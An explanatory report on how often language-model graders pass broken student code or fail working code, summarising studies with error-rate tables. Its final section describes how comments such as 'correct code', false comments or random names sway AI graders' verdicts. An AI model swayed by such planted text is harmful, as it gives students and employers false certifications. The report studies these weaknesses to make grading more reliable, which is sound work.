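# Reliability of language-model grading of student code: when broken programs pass

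## How is student code graded, and what is a false certification?

Automated grading of student code began in the 1960s, and for most of its history it has meant running a student's program and comparing the results with known answers. In the past few years, some courses and online learning platforms have started grading with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A *model grader* is a language model that receives a task, a student's code and usually a written list of marking criteria, and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict, often without running the code.

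*Broken code* is code that does not do what the task requires, even if it looks plausible and compiles (meaning the computer can translate it into a form that runs). The task may require a particular method as well as a result. If it asks for a recursive function, which is one that calls itself, a program that uses a loop instead is broken even if its output is right. A *false certification* is a passing grade or credential awarded to broken code.

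### Three ways to mark a program

The oldest method is to run the code on a *test suite*, a set of inputs with expected outputs. The grading software runs the student's program on each input, compares the output with the expected output and reports a pass or a fail for each test. The program has to run and have the structure the tests require, including the right function names and sometimes the exact format of the printed output. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2023) reviewed 121 papers on such tools in *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education*. Most of the tools checked correctness, mainly with unit tests (small tests of single parts of a program), and few assessed whether the code was readable or easy to maintain. Thorough suites take considerable effort to write, so instructors often set short, tightly specified assignments.

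Tests check a program only on the inputs in the suite, and they can fail to detect a wrong method. *Discovering Multiple Design Approaches in Programming Assignment Submissions* (KN, Chakrabarti and Gupta, 2021) gives the example of a program that produces the same output as Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, but is not a correct solution. A suite can also be too strict. In a programming task described in *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback* (2024), the tests required values accurate to the twelfth decimal digit, and correct solutions failed because of rounding.

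A human marker works from the program text, the task and a *rubric*, the written list of criteria and marks, and produces a score with comments. The marker can judge design, give credit for a good idea badly executed and recognise an approach nobody anticipated. To find out how the program behaves, though, the marker has to trace the code line by line or run it. Some rubrics are written on the assumption that someone has run it. One in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) reserves its top correctness band for solutions that pass every test case, and puts code that compiles but passes fewer than a quarter of them in the lowest. Marking also varies from person to person, and splitting a large class among several markers increases the variation, as Messer and colleagues note.

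A model grader gets much the same material as the human marker, in a prompt. The prompt in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) contains the question, the student's solution, and instructions for the model to work out its own solution, compare it with the student's, and return a label (correct, almost correct or incorrect) with feedback in plain English. None of these steps runs the student's code, so the model has to infer from the text what the program would do.

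Some systems give the model the student's outputs as well as the code. *ITAS* (2026), a tutoring system used to teach quantum computing, does this and gets back a single true-or-false value for "passed", with the reasoning behind it. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) presents a grader for Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code, prose, results and plots) that also passes the saved results to the model. Saved outputs help, but they only show how the program behaved on the inputs the student tried, and a student who had tried the failing input would quite possibly have fixed the bug.

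Courses can also use these methods in sequence. Memon and Mohamed (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading*, propose a pipeline for introductory courses that runs the test suite first. Programs that pass are graded automatically, and only those that fail go to a language model, which decides how much partial credit to give. This saves money, but the model can't catch broken code that passes the tests.

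### Why courses adopted model graders

Class size is the most obvious reason to automate grading. In 2025, a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, surveyed programming teachers. Of the 464 courses they described, 113 had more than 100 students, according to Gordon, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *ACM Task Force on Generative AI and Programming Assessment Final Report*. Marking by hand becomes impractical at that size, and having students mark each other's work scales but often gives inconsistent results, as *StepGrade* (2025) observes.

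Test suites already made it possible to grade code at scale, but a single test is all or nothing, so a student who was one character away from a working program can score the same as one who wrote nonsense. The problem is worst when code does not compile. *Teaching Python programming with automatic assessment and feedback provision* (2015) describes a course with about 500 students a year and some 20 assignments each, in which one stray space could stop the testing software from loading a student's file. Strictly, such a file deserved zero, but it might contain valid answers to several exercises, so the staff invited students to resubmit. A language model can read a file that will not run and estimate how much of it is right.

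Another reason to grade with language models is feedback, since a test suite often reports only which tests passed and what output it expected. Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026), in *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, combined unit tests with explanations written by a language model and piloted the system in an engineering course of 191 students, because large courses struggle to return detailed comments on time. Open-ended assignments are a further reason, because there is no single output to test against when students must choose a model, fit it to data, plot the result and defend the choice. Hajizada and colleagues had their system generate a rubric from the instructor's solution and then loosen every criterion tied too closely to that solution, so that students who took another valid route would not lose marks.

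Running costs are low. Their preferred model, GPT-4.1, cost about $0.11 per student to grade a homework notebook once, so a course the size of the Python one, with 10,000 submissions a year, would pay roughly $1,100. Staff time costs far more, and the amount saved depends on how much checking staff still do. Hajizada and colleagues cite an assistant that cut grading time by 24% when teaching assistants accepted or overrode each of its ratings.

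So far, few US faculty members report using generative AI to grade student work. In an autumn 2025 survey of 1,057 faculty members, 2% said they used it "a lot" for grading and 9% "a little", according to *The AI Challenge* (2026), by Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities. The sample was not scientific, and only 11% of respondents taught physical science, mathematics or computer science, so the survey is weak evidence about programming courses. It also leaves out online platforms. In *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation*, Hall (2026) expects this use to grow as vendors build grading tools into the course software colleges already use.

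### A function that looks right

Suppose a task reads: "Given a list of at least two quiz marks, drop one lowest mark and return the average of the rest." A student hands in this Python function:

```python
def average_without_lowest(marks):
    # Drop the lowest mark, then average the rest.
    lowest = min(marks)
    kept = [mark for mark in marks if mark != lowest]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
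```

The names fit the task and the comment describes a sensible plan. The function also gives the right answer whenever one mark is lower than all the others. For example, it returns 8.5 for 4, 7 and 10. But the line that builds `kept` removes every mark equal to the lowest, when the task is to remove only one. A student who missed two quizzes and scored 0, 0, 8, 9 and 10 should get 27/4, or 6.75, but the function returns 9. If all the marks are equal, it removes them all and crashes when it divides by zero.

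Tied marks are fairly common. If five whole-number marks are drawn at random from 0 to 10, two or more tie for lowest about 21% of the time.

A test suite can catch this fault only if it includes at least one list with such a tie. Any such list is enough, because the function gets all of them wrong. But an instructor who writes a few examples by hand may well choose distinct numbers, since they make the expected answer easier to see. Three random lists of the kind just described would also all miss the fault about 49% of the time (0.79 cubed).

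A human marker who only reads the code has to stop at `!=`, ask what happens if two marks equal the lowest, and work through an example. This isn't hard, but it requires doubting a line that appears to do exactly what the comment above it describes. A marker who doubts the line can run the program on 0, 0, 8, 9, 10 and know within seconds whether it works.

The model grader has to answer the same question, usually without being able to run the code. If prompted to write its own solution first, it might sort the marks and leave out the first one. The student's version then looks different, but that proves little, because students can solve a problem correctly in many ways. The model would have to find an input for which the two versions give different outputs and trace both correctly.

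*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports a manual analysis of cases in which language models judged wrong code to be correct. The most common cause, at 37%, was a bug that the model missed, such as a missing check for null (absent) values that the task description had explicitly requested. Another 32% of the errors occurred because the model lacked context about other code that the function needed to use. Memon and Mohamed had GPT-4 apply a rubric directly to short Java programs and found that it sometimes missed deeper logic faults, especially in programs that looked well structured. Another language model wrote the programs to imitate students' work, so the results indicate the kind of error that can occur, but not how often it occurs in a real class.

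### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader can be wrong about a program in two ways:

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Working code** | Correct pass | False rejection |
| **Broken code** | False acceptance | Correct fail |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of broken programs that a grader passes, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of working programs that it fails. Because the two rates have different denominators, a grader can judge most programs correctly and still pass a large share of the broken ones. If a class submits 80 working programs and 20 broken ones, a grader that passes 5 of the broken programs and fails 4 of the working ones judges 91 of the 100 correctly. Its false rejection rate is 4/80, or 5%, but its false acceptance rate is 5/20, or 25%.

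The names for these errors vary between papers. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), "positive" means that the grader accepted the code, so a false positive is buggy code that passed. *Automating Autograding* (2024), which compares test suites written by instructors with suites written by a language model, uses the term the same way. But researchers who think of grading as a search for defects tend to call finding a defect the positive result, which swaps the labels. *Semi-Supervised Verified Feedback Generation* (2016) compares its own checking tool with the tests on CodeChef, a programming-contest site. In that paper, the false positives are 12 correct submissions that CodeChef had marked wrong, mostly over output formatting, and the false negatives are faulty submissions that CodeChef had accepted. KN and colleagues also call a missed defect a false negative. A reader who compares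 false positive rates across papers without checking the definitions may be comparing opposite errors.

False acceptance differs from false certification. A false acceptance is a grader's verdict, which an instructor may still overturn before it becomes a grade. Broken code can also pass when the grader detects the fault. Memon and Mohamed had their model score syntax, logic, output correctness and style out of 10 each. A grader that detected the tied-marks bug might reasonably give the quiz function 10, 6, 6 and 10, for a total of 80%, a comfortable pass in most courses. That score seems fair as a reward for progress, but if the pass is meant to show that the student can write a working function, it is a false certification caused by the pass mark.

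### Practice, grades and credentials

Teachers distinguish formative assessment, which is meant to help students learn, from summative assessment, which judges what they have learned against a standard. Grading code has a further step, in which the grade becomes a credential that people outside the course rely on.

In practice exercises, a wrong verdict leaves the student with a misunderstanding or wastes their time. A student whose faulty quiz function passes goes on believing that `!=` drops one mark. *Semi-Supervised Verified Feedback Generation* warns that students may not realise their mistakes in this way. A student whose working program fails looks for a bug that does not exist, and a model may wrongly describe one. When the twelve-digit tests rejected correct solutions, GPT-4, whose prompt included the failed test results, described errors that were not in the code. Both kinds of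 harm can usually be repaired, since the student can resubmit and a later exercise may reveal the misunderstanding.

A course grade is harder to undo. It goes on the record and can decide who moves on to the next course, which builds on what the student supposedly knows. Students also have more reason to contest a failing mark on a working program than a good mark on a broken one, which they may not know is wrong. In their machine-learning course, Hajizada and colleagues had an instructor review every score before the student received it, which was feasible with 24 students.

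An employer who relies on a certificate can be harmed by a grading error but cannot repeat the grading, because the employer has neither the code nor the rubric nor the tests. A certificate may also rest on a single final project, so one false acceptance is enough to produce it, whereas one wrong mark among 20 assignments barely changes an average. False rejection does more harm too, because a capable programmer may lose a job offer or pay to retake the test.

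## How often do language models pass code that does not work?

In experiments, language models have passed anywhere from none to 95% of the broken programs they were asked to judge. To know which programs are broken, researchers either plant bugs in correct ones or sort existing ones with a test suite. They then count the model's wrong verdicts. Newer models do better on some kinds of code, but the kind of code seems to matter more than the model's age. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, passed about 3% of the broken solutions to hard contest problems in one experiment and at least 77% of the broken changes to open-source projects in another. None of these experiments used students' work, so a teacher has to judge which one most resembles the assignment.

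### Short functions with a planted bug

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, by Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen, covers over 700 tasks from three public collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python functions, each with a description of what it should do. QuixBugs is a much smaller set of classic algorithms with known defects. Each task has a correct program and a broken version with a fault such as a wrong operator, a wrong value or a missing step, for a total of more than 1,400 programs.

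In their simplest prompt, they gave the model the description and the code and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the code met the requirement. The model received no tests and did not run any code. The results, published in March 2026, come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Each table cell gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate, in percent.

| Model (release) | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
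|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 2.4 / 26.2 | 3.7 / 35.9 | 10.9 / 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 2.4 / 26.2 | 6.6 / 58.5 | 5.0 / 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 8.5 / 25.6 | 10.3 / 34.7 | 22.5 / 25.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (2025) | 6.7 / 35.9 | 5.3 / 60.9 | 40.0 / 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 17.1 / 57.3 | 3.6 / 74.7 | 27.5 / 52.5 |

On HumanEval, GPT-4o passed 4 broken programs and failed 43 working ones. None of the other models passed broken programs at a higher rate than it failed working ones on any collection. A teacher who saw only this table would worry more about students losing marks for working code than about broken code passing.

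These false acceptance rates may understate how often models pass broken code, though. The functions are only a few lines long, and HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the correct versions in training, which would have made the bugs easier to detect. The models passed more broken code on QuixBugs, where each program is a complete algorithm with a small error, but that collection is too small to give more than a rough rate.

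The false rejection rates may be too high because Jin and Chen counted every rejection of a collection's own reference solution as wrong, and a reference solution can reflect just one of several reasonable readings of the task. MBPP often describes a task in a single sentence, while HumanEval usually adds worked examples. All five models rejected a larger share of the working programs on MBPP, by at least nine percentage points. Some of those rejections were probably fair responses to a vague task, though a student who reads such a task as its author intended still deserves to pass.

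### What changes when the model must explain itself

Jin and Chen then asked for more. One prompt requested a verdict followed by a short explanation. The longest had three steps: answer yes or no; if the answer is no, explain why and point to particular lines; if the answer is no, write a corrected version. Many people would expect a model to judge better when it has to justify itself. GPT-4o mostly became stricter, as the HumanEval results show (again false acceptance, then false rejection, in percent):

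| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 / 26.2 | 0.0 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 / 26.2 | 1.2 / 34.1 | 0.6 / 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 / 25.6 | 7.3 / 23.2 | 5.5 / 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7 / 35.9 | 14.6 / 31.1 | 4.9 / 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 / 57.3 | 6.7 / 86.6 | 6.1 / 84.1 |

On MBPP, GPT-4o judged a little over 500 working programs and about as many broken ones. With the plain prompt, it passed 19 broken programs and failed 184 working ones. With the longest prompt, it passed almost no broken programs but failed 451 working ones. For each additional broken program it caught, it failed about 14 more working ones. Its share of correct verdicts fell from roughly 80% to 56%, while a grader that failed every program would have scored 50%.

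The wording of the request, rather than better reasoning, must have caused the shift. GPT-4o writes its answer from left to right, and both longer prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't inform the verdict. In the longest prompt, both extra steps apply only if the answer is no, which may hint that there is a fault to find. Jin and Chen suggest that detailed prompts push a model towards excessive fault-finding, and that they may also imply different criteria, such as good style, that are not part of the task.

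This is awkward for courses, because written feedback is one of the main reasons to use a model grader. A prompt that asks for a verdict and comments in a single reply is much like the prompts that made GPT-4o reject most of the working code. An instructor could ask for the verdict and the comments in separate requests, although Jin and Chen did not test this.

An instructor also would not know in advance which way a given model's grading will shift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted in the same direction as GPT-4o, but much less. Mistral Small shifted in the opposite direction on HumanEval when asked for an explanation, passing more than twice as many broken programs as before and failing slightly fewer working ones.

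The rates also vary between runs of the same prompt. Jin and Chen reran the longest prompt as the baseline for a filter that checks each rejection by testing the model's proposed repair. In the two runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36% and 46% of the working HumanEval programs, and Llama 3.1 8B passed 30% and 17.5% of the broken QuixBugs programs. Gaps of a few points between models in these tables are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

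### Why models fail working code

When a model fails a working program, its explanation must contain a mistake somewhere. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 such explanations by their main complaint:

| Complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the task does not contain | 14.1% |
| There is an error at a boundary, such as `<` in place of `<=` | 13.2% |
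| The code breaks a requirement that the model has misread | 11.7% |

Few of the false rejections were about speed, style or rounding. Most were based on claims about what the program does, often with no example of an input on which it would fail. An experienced programmer would ask for the failing input, but a beginner who is unsure of the code may believe the grader and change parts that work.

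Some explanations contradict the verdict they accompany. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare the two and found that the type of contradiction varied by model. When GPT-4o's verdict and explanation conflicted, it had nearly always failed a program it described as correct (93% of 61 cases). Gemini 2.0 Flash had usually passed a program while describing a defect in it (88% of 147 cases). If the defect is real, the model has accepted a broken program despite describing the fault, and grading software that stores only the verdict would lose that description.

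Models can also reject a broken program but misdiagnose the fault. Among broken programs that the models rejected under the longest prompt, the explanation described the right symptom in over 90% of cases, but the right type of fault in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and the collection. The symptom is easier to get right, since "gives incorrect output" fits most broken programs.

One of their examples is a function that counts the digits of a number. It should remove digits until the number reaches 0, but the broken version has the loop condition `while n != 12`. The model correctly marked the code as wrong and explained that for 12345 the loop stops too early, at 12. It then wrote that 11223305 has the same problem, but removing digits from that number never produces 12, so the loop would run forever. The model also described the fault as missing logic, although the program only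 needs the 12 changed to 0. A student who received this feedback could get the right mark and still look for the bug in the wrong place.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, published by Crupi and colleagues in July 2025, examines code written in real attempts to solve a problem. Mistakes in such code are closer to students' mistakes than bugs planted by changing one symbol in a correct program. Eight language models tried to solve problems from CoderEval, a collection of Java and Python functions from real software projects. The models then judged their own solutions, one another's, and the original developers' code. They saw the problem description, the function's signature (its name and inputs) and the candidate code. A test suite determined whether the code was correct.

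The researchers first checked the tests and found that, for 26 of the 230 Java problems, a function that was empty or returned a fixed dummy value passed every test. They removed those problems and any whose reference solution failed the tests, leaving 184 in Java and 190 in Python. The models had 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions to judge.

The best grader was GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023:

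| GPT-4-turbo | Broken code passed | Working code failed |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 50% | 28% |
| Python | 35% | 54% |

These rates differ greatly from GPT-4o's on HumanEval. In Python, GPT-4-turbo passed 46% of the working functions and 35% of the broken ones, so a pass gave an instructor very little evidence that the code worked. The smaller models were worse. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B passed 82% of working Java functions and 79% of broken ones, which is close to passing programs at random.

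The researchers traced 37% of the false acceptances they examined to missed bugs, 32% to missing context, and 27% to an ambiguous task description. Passing code that meets the task as written is hard to call a grading mistake. But the researchers sampled 15 false acceptances from each of the eight models and pooled them, so these percentages reflect the weak graders as much as GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo had the same share of ambiguous cases, it would still have passed more than a third of the broken Java functions for other reasons.

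Missing context can explain individual mistakes, but not why the models were poor graders overall. Many CoderEval functions depend on other code that the model was not given, so Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 138 problems without outside dependencies, and their conclusions did not change.

In another test, they took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly passed, and used a tool to put one random bug into each. Both models then rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. So GPT-4-turbo passed at most 12% of the functions with planted bugs, but half of the broken Java functions that models had written in a real attempt at the problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models had already judged the original 332 functions correctly, so these were probably easier. Even so, a low error rate on planted bugs seems to be weak evidence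 that a model will catch natural ones.

The models also changed their verdicts when the researchers rewrote the same functions without changing what they do, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, although it had passed the originals. Some of its success with the planted bugs may therefore come from a tendency to reject any altered version.

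GPT-4-turbo judged incorrect 47% of the Java functions written by the original developers, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of working Java functions overall. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code is less natural to a language model. Another possible explanation is that the developers' code covers every problem, while working code from models exists only for problems that a model could solve, which are presumably easier. Either way, the figure for human code is the one that should interest a course whose students write their own programs.

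Changing the prompt barely affected GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests here, which seems to conflict with Jin and Chen. Across four prompts, including two that asked for reasoning before the verdict, Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) stayed between 0.15 and 0.21 for Java and between 0.05 and 0.11 for Python. The two results may still be compatible, because kappa combines both kinds of error in one number and can stay much the same while false acceptances fall and false rejections rise.

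### Newer models on contest problems

GPT-4-turbo is now three years old, and GPT-4o is almost as old. The strongest models of 2026 write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and they grade self-contained programs far better than either.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models in October on 900 C++ programs. Five human programmers and five language models had written the programs as attempts at 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. A third of the programs passed all the official tests, and the rest ranged from near misses to programs that failed most tests. Each model being tested read the problem and the code, without running anything, and gave a verdict. If it rejected the program for anything other than a compile error, it also had to write a short script to generate an input on which the program fails.

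The rates below follow from the accuracy figures that Deng and colleagues report. Each cell gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate, rounded to whole percentages. A working program that received no verdict counts as rejected.

| Model (release) | Easier problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 7 / 3 | 4 / 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 4 / 6 | 3 / 32 |
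| GLM-5.2 (2026) | 6 / 6 | 8 / 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 22 / 3 | 25 / 31 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 46 / 26 | 25 / 50 |

On the easier problems, GPT-5.5 passed about 12 of 180 broken programs and rejected 3 of 90 working ones. No model in the earlier experiments did nearly as well on both measures. On the harder problems, the top two models still passed few broken programs but rejected many more working ones. When GPT-5.5 rejected a program, it could usually demonstrate the fault, and its scripts triggered failures in about 92% of the broken programs in both groups. Requiring a failing input prevents a grader from rejecting a program with only a vague claim that the logic is wrong, but Deng and colleagues did not test whether this requirement reduces false rejections.

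More accurate grading costs more. GPT-5.5's output cost an estimated $0.29 per program and Claude Opus 4.8's $1.13, compared with $0.0007 for GPT-OSS-120B. For a course with 10,000 submissions a year, that is about $2,900, $11,300 and $7 respectively. Most coursework is shorter than a contest problem and would cost less to judge. Even so, GPT-OSS-120B's low price makes it an obvious temptation, although it passed nearly half of the broken programs on the easier problems.

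Models can also catch faults that tests have missed. Deng and colleagues gave the same models 1,046 submissions from another contest site, each of which had passed the standard tests before a user found an input that broke it. GPT-5.5 flagged 90% of these and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 76%. Every program was broken, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Training a model to pass fewer broken programs led to the same trade-off as Jin and Chen's prompts. Deng and colleagues trained a smaller model, Arbiter, to judge contest programs with the help of code it could run. In one version, they deducted extra points each time it passed a broken program. On the harder problems, this cut false acceptances from about 46 to 31 but raised false rejections from 49 to 78. That is about two extra false rejections for each false acceptance avoided, a much better ratio than GPT-4o's. They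 left the penalty out of the final version.

Difficulty matters even more for small models. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models from 2025 a correct solution and a subtly broken one to the same problem and asked which was correct. This should be easier than grading a single solution, because exactly one of the two is always wrong. The models chose correctly 94% of the time on easy problems, 75% on medium ones and 45% on hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. An instructor who pilots a small model on easy exercises could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will grade a harder final project.

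The newest models vary in how reliably they recognise code that does not compile. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested models on refactorings, which are changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does. In 185 cases, the change caused a compilation error, which a compiler would have caught with very little computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised all 185, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 9 wrong, GPT-5.4 got 11 wrong and the small GPT-OSS-20B got 41 wrong.

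### Newer models on larger projects

Language models pass broken code much more often when they grade changes to whole software projects. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models in November, including some of the strongest then available. They first had the models work as coding agents, meaning each could edit a project's files, run the code and decide when the job was done. The agents worked on requests taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, and the researchers used hidden tests to check which requests the agents had actually completed.

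Each model then reviewed finished work. From each of the ten models, Cuadron and Gupta chose 109 broken changes and paired each with a working change that the same model had made for the same request in another attempt. The pairing prevents a reviewer from scoring well just by preferring one author's style or by spotting the harder requests. Reviewers were not told which model had written the code and, unlike the models in the tables above, could write and run their own tests.

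None of the ten models was reliable, and 53% of their verdicts overall were right. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, passed 77% of the broken changes and failed 8% of the working ones. GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, passed 40% of the broken changes but failed 58% of the working ones, so its verdict was almost unrelated to whether the code worked. Seven of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, were lenient and passed between 77% and 95% of the broken changes. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were all from OpenAI and were stricter, failing between 41% and 58% of the working changes.

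Claude Opus 4.8 was among the lenient reviewers, though it passed only 3% or 4% of the broken contest programs. The model was the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from the work it had to judge. A contest problem states everything the program must do, and the program fits in one file. A change to a project can break something elsewhere that the request never mentions. Cuadron and Gupta found that such breakage was the most common cause of failure for all but one of the agents.

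Selection probably matters as well. The agents had submitted each broken change as finished, usually after their own tests passed, so the easy mistakes were already gone. The specifications may also account for part of the gap. Language models wrote them from the hidden tests and no human reviewed them, so some "broken" changes may have failed because of a detail the specification left unclear. Models from three families checked every specification against its tests, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

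Student work spans the same range. A first-year exercise with a precise description is closer to the contest programs or HumanEval, and a strong 2026 model may grade it well. A final project has many files and loose requirements. A careful student tries it out before handing it in, so the remaining faults are ones the student did not notice, much like those the reviewers in November mostly let through.

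## Which features of a program mislead the grader?

Comments, variable names and unused code can change a model grader's verdict without changing what the program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), adding the comment "correct code" to broken Python programs raised the share that GPT-4o passed from 37% to 49%. False comments about how the code works had the opposite effect, raising the share of working programs that GPT-4o failed from 15% to 40%. Even with no comments, GPT-4o passed these broken programs about ten times as often as those from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

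### Wrong answers from real contests

Moon and colleagues took their programs from CodeNet, a public collection of programming contest submissions. They used problems from the AtCoder Beginner Contest, an entry-level series, to keep the difficulty fairly even. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they chose 200 problems and randomly picked one correct and one incorrect submission per problem, for a total of 2,000 programs. The incorrect ones all compiled and ran but gave wrong answers. They then deleted every comment from the programs.

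Six general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025 read each task and program without running the code. They were prompted to reason through the logic before giving a verdict. Each cell gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate, in percent.

| Model | C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.6 / 10.5 | 36.9 / 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.1 / 22.0 | 36.5 / 20.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.7 / 34.8 | 19.3 / 35.8 |
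| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.5 / 45.0 | 16.5 / 51.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.3 / 49.5 | 7.3 / 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 / 71.9 | 5.3 / 88.0 |

GPT-4o recognised 58.4% of the wrong C++ programs and 63.1% of the wrong Python programs, so it passed about 42% and 37%. In the other three languages, it passed between 37% and 44% of the wrong programs.

In Python, every model that passed more broken programs than another also failed fewer working ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were all 72% to 74% accurate overall, but GPT-4o mostly erred by passing broken code and Claude by failing working code. Llama 3.1 8B passed few broken programs only because it failed nearly everything.

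### Why GPT-4o passed so few broken programs elsewhere

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, GPT-4o passed only 2% to 11% of the broken programs when the prompt asked for just a yes or no. Jin and Chen used mostly planted bugs and very well-known tasks, and their prompt did not allow for reasoning. Any of these could explain the gap.

To separate accuracy from strictness, the table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the three models that appear in both studies, weighting working and broken programs equally. Guessing would score 50%.

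| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs | Contest submissions in Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 | 80 | 77 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 78 | 76 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 61 | 60 | 53 |

All three models judged the contest submissions least accurately, so these programs were probably harder to judge. But Llama 3.1 8B became stricter on them, while GPT-4o became much more lenient. GPT-4o passed 11% of the broken programs in QuixBugs and 37% of those among the Python submissions. It was only three points more accurate on QuixBugs, so most of that difference must be due to leniency.

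*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how planted bugs affect the grading of hardware designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Twelve models judged two broken versions of each of 42 designs, one with a single planted fault and one that was a language model's failed attempt at the task. The graders passed the failed attempts in 28 of 504 judgments and the designs with planted faults in 9 of 504. The tasks and the prompt were the same for both versions, so the kind of bug must explain the difference. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to see, while a natural mistake sits in code that a model wrote to look right.

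Natural bugs were therefore about three times as likely to go undetected. If the same ratio applied to GPT-4o, its rates on HumanEval and MBPP would rise to roughly 8% and 12%, still far below 37%. The ratio could be larger for mistakes made by people, which Mahmud did not test. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much larger gap in reviews of changes to software projects. The models' F1 score, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of warnings that are right, was 92% lower on real bugs than on planted ones. But the planted bugs were also smaller and of more familiar kinds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planting them.

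The prompt probably matters too. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. Given this prompt, GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4o, passed 2% of the broken designs and failed 59% of the working ones. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. The three models that improved most did so mainly by failing fewer working designs. Telling these models to reason step by step did not help if the verdict still came first. In 15 responses to the standard prompt, a model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one.

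This partly fits GPT-4o's behaviour. When Moon and colleagues asked it to reason before grading, it marked fewer working programs as broken than it did in Jin and Chen's study. It is less clear that the prompt also made it pass more broken programs.

It is unclear how much familiarity matters, because none of these experiments varied it alone. The models may have seen the HumanEval and MBPP solutions in training, but they may also have seen many of the contest solutions, because CodeNet has been public since 2021 too. Length seems to matter little. GPT-4o passed 37% of the broken programs in both Java and Python, even though the Java programs were nearly five times as long.

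The most likely explanation is that natural mistakes are harder to find than planted ones and that the prompt made GPT-4o less strict, but the data do not show how much each contributed. Neither team tested this directly by giving GPT-4o the same contest submissions with a yes-or-no prompt. The contest results are the better guide for a course that uses a model of this generation, because students' bugs are not planted.

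### Comments that praise or criticise the code

Moon and colleagues next altered every program in six ways, one at a time, without affecting its behaviour. The table shows the results for Python, again with false acceptance first and false rejection second.

| Alteration | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 / 15.3 | 36.5 / 20.3 | 19.3 / 35.8 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 49.0 / 7.8 | 48.2 / 11.9 | 34.7 / 17.2 |
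| Comment: an expert wrote this | 39.2 / 15.4 | 39.8 / 18.7 | 18.7 / 36.8 |
| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 29.0 / 20.4 | 32.2 / 24.0 | 13.2 / 46.8 |
| Two or three false comments | 17.5 / 39.5 | 23.5 / 31.2 | 14.5 / 51.3 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 44.6 / 12.7 | 48.2 / 15.7 | 31.0 / 27.0 |
| One unused function | 32.8 / 22.3 | 43.2 / 18.4 | 19.8 / 39.3 |

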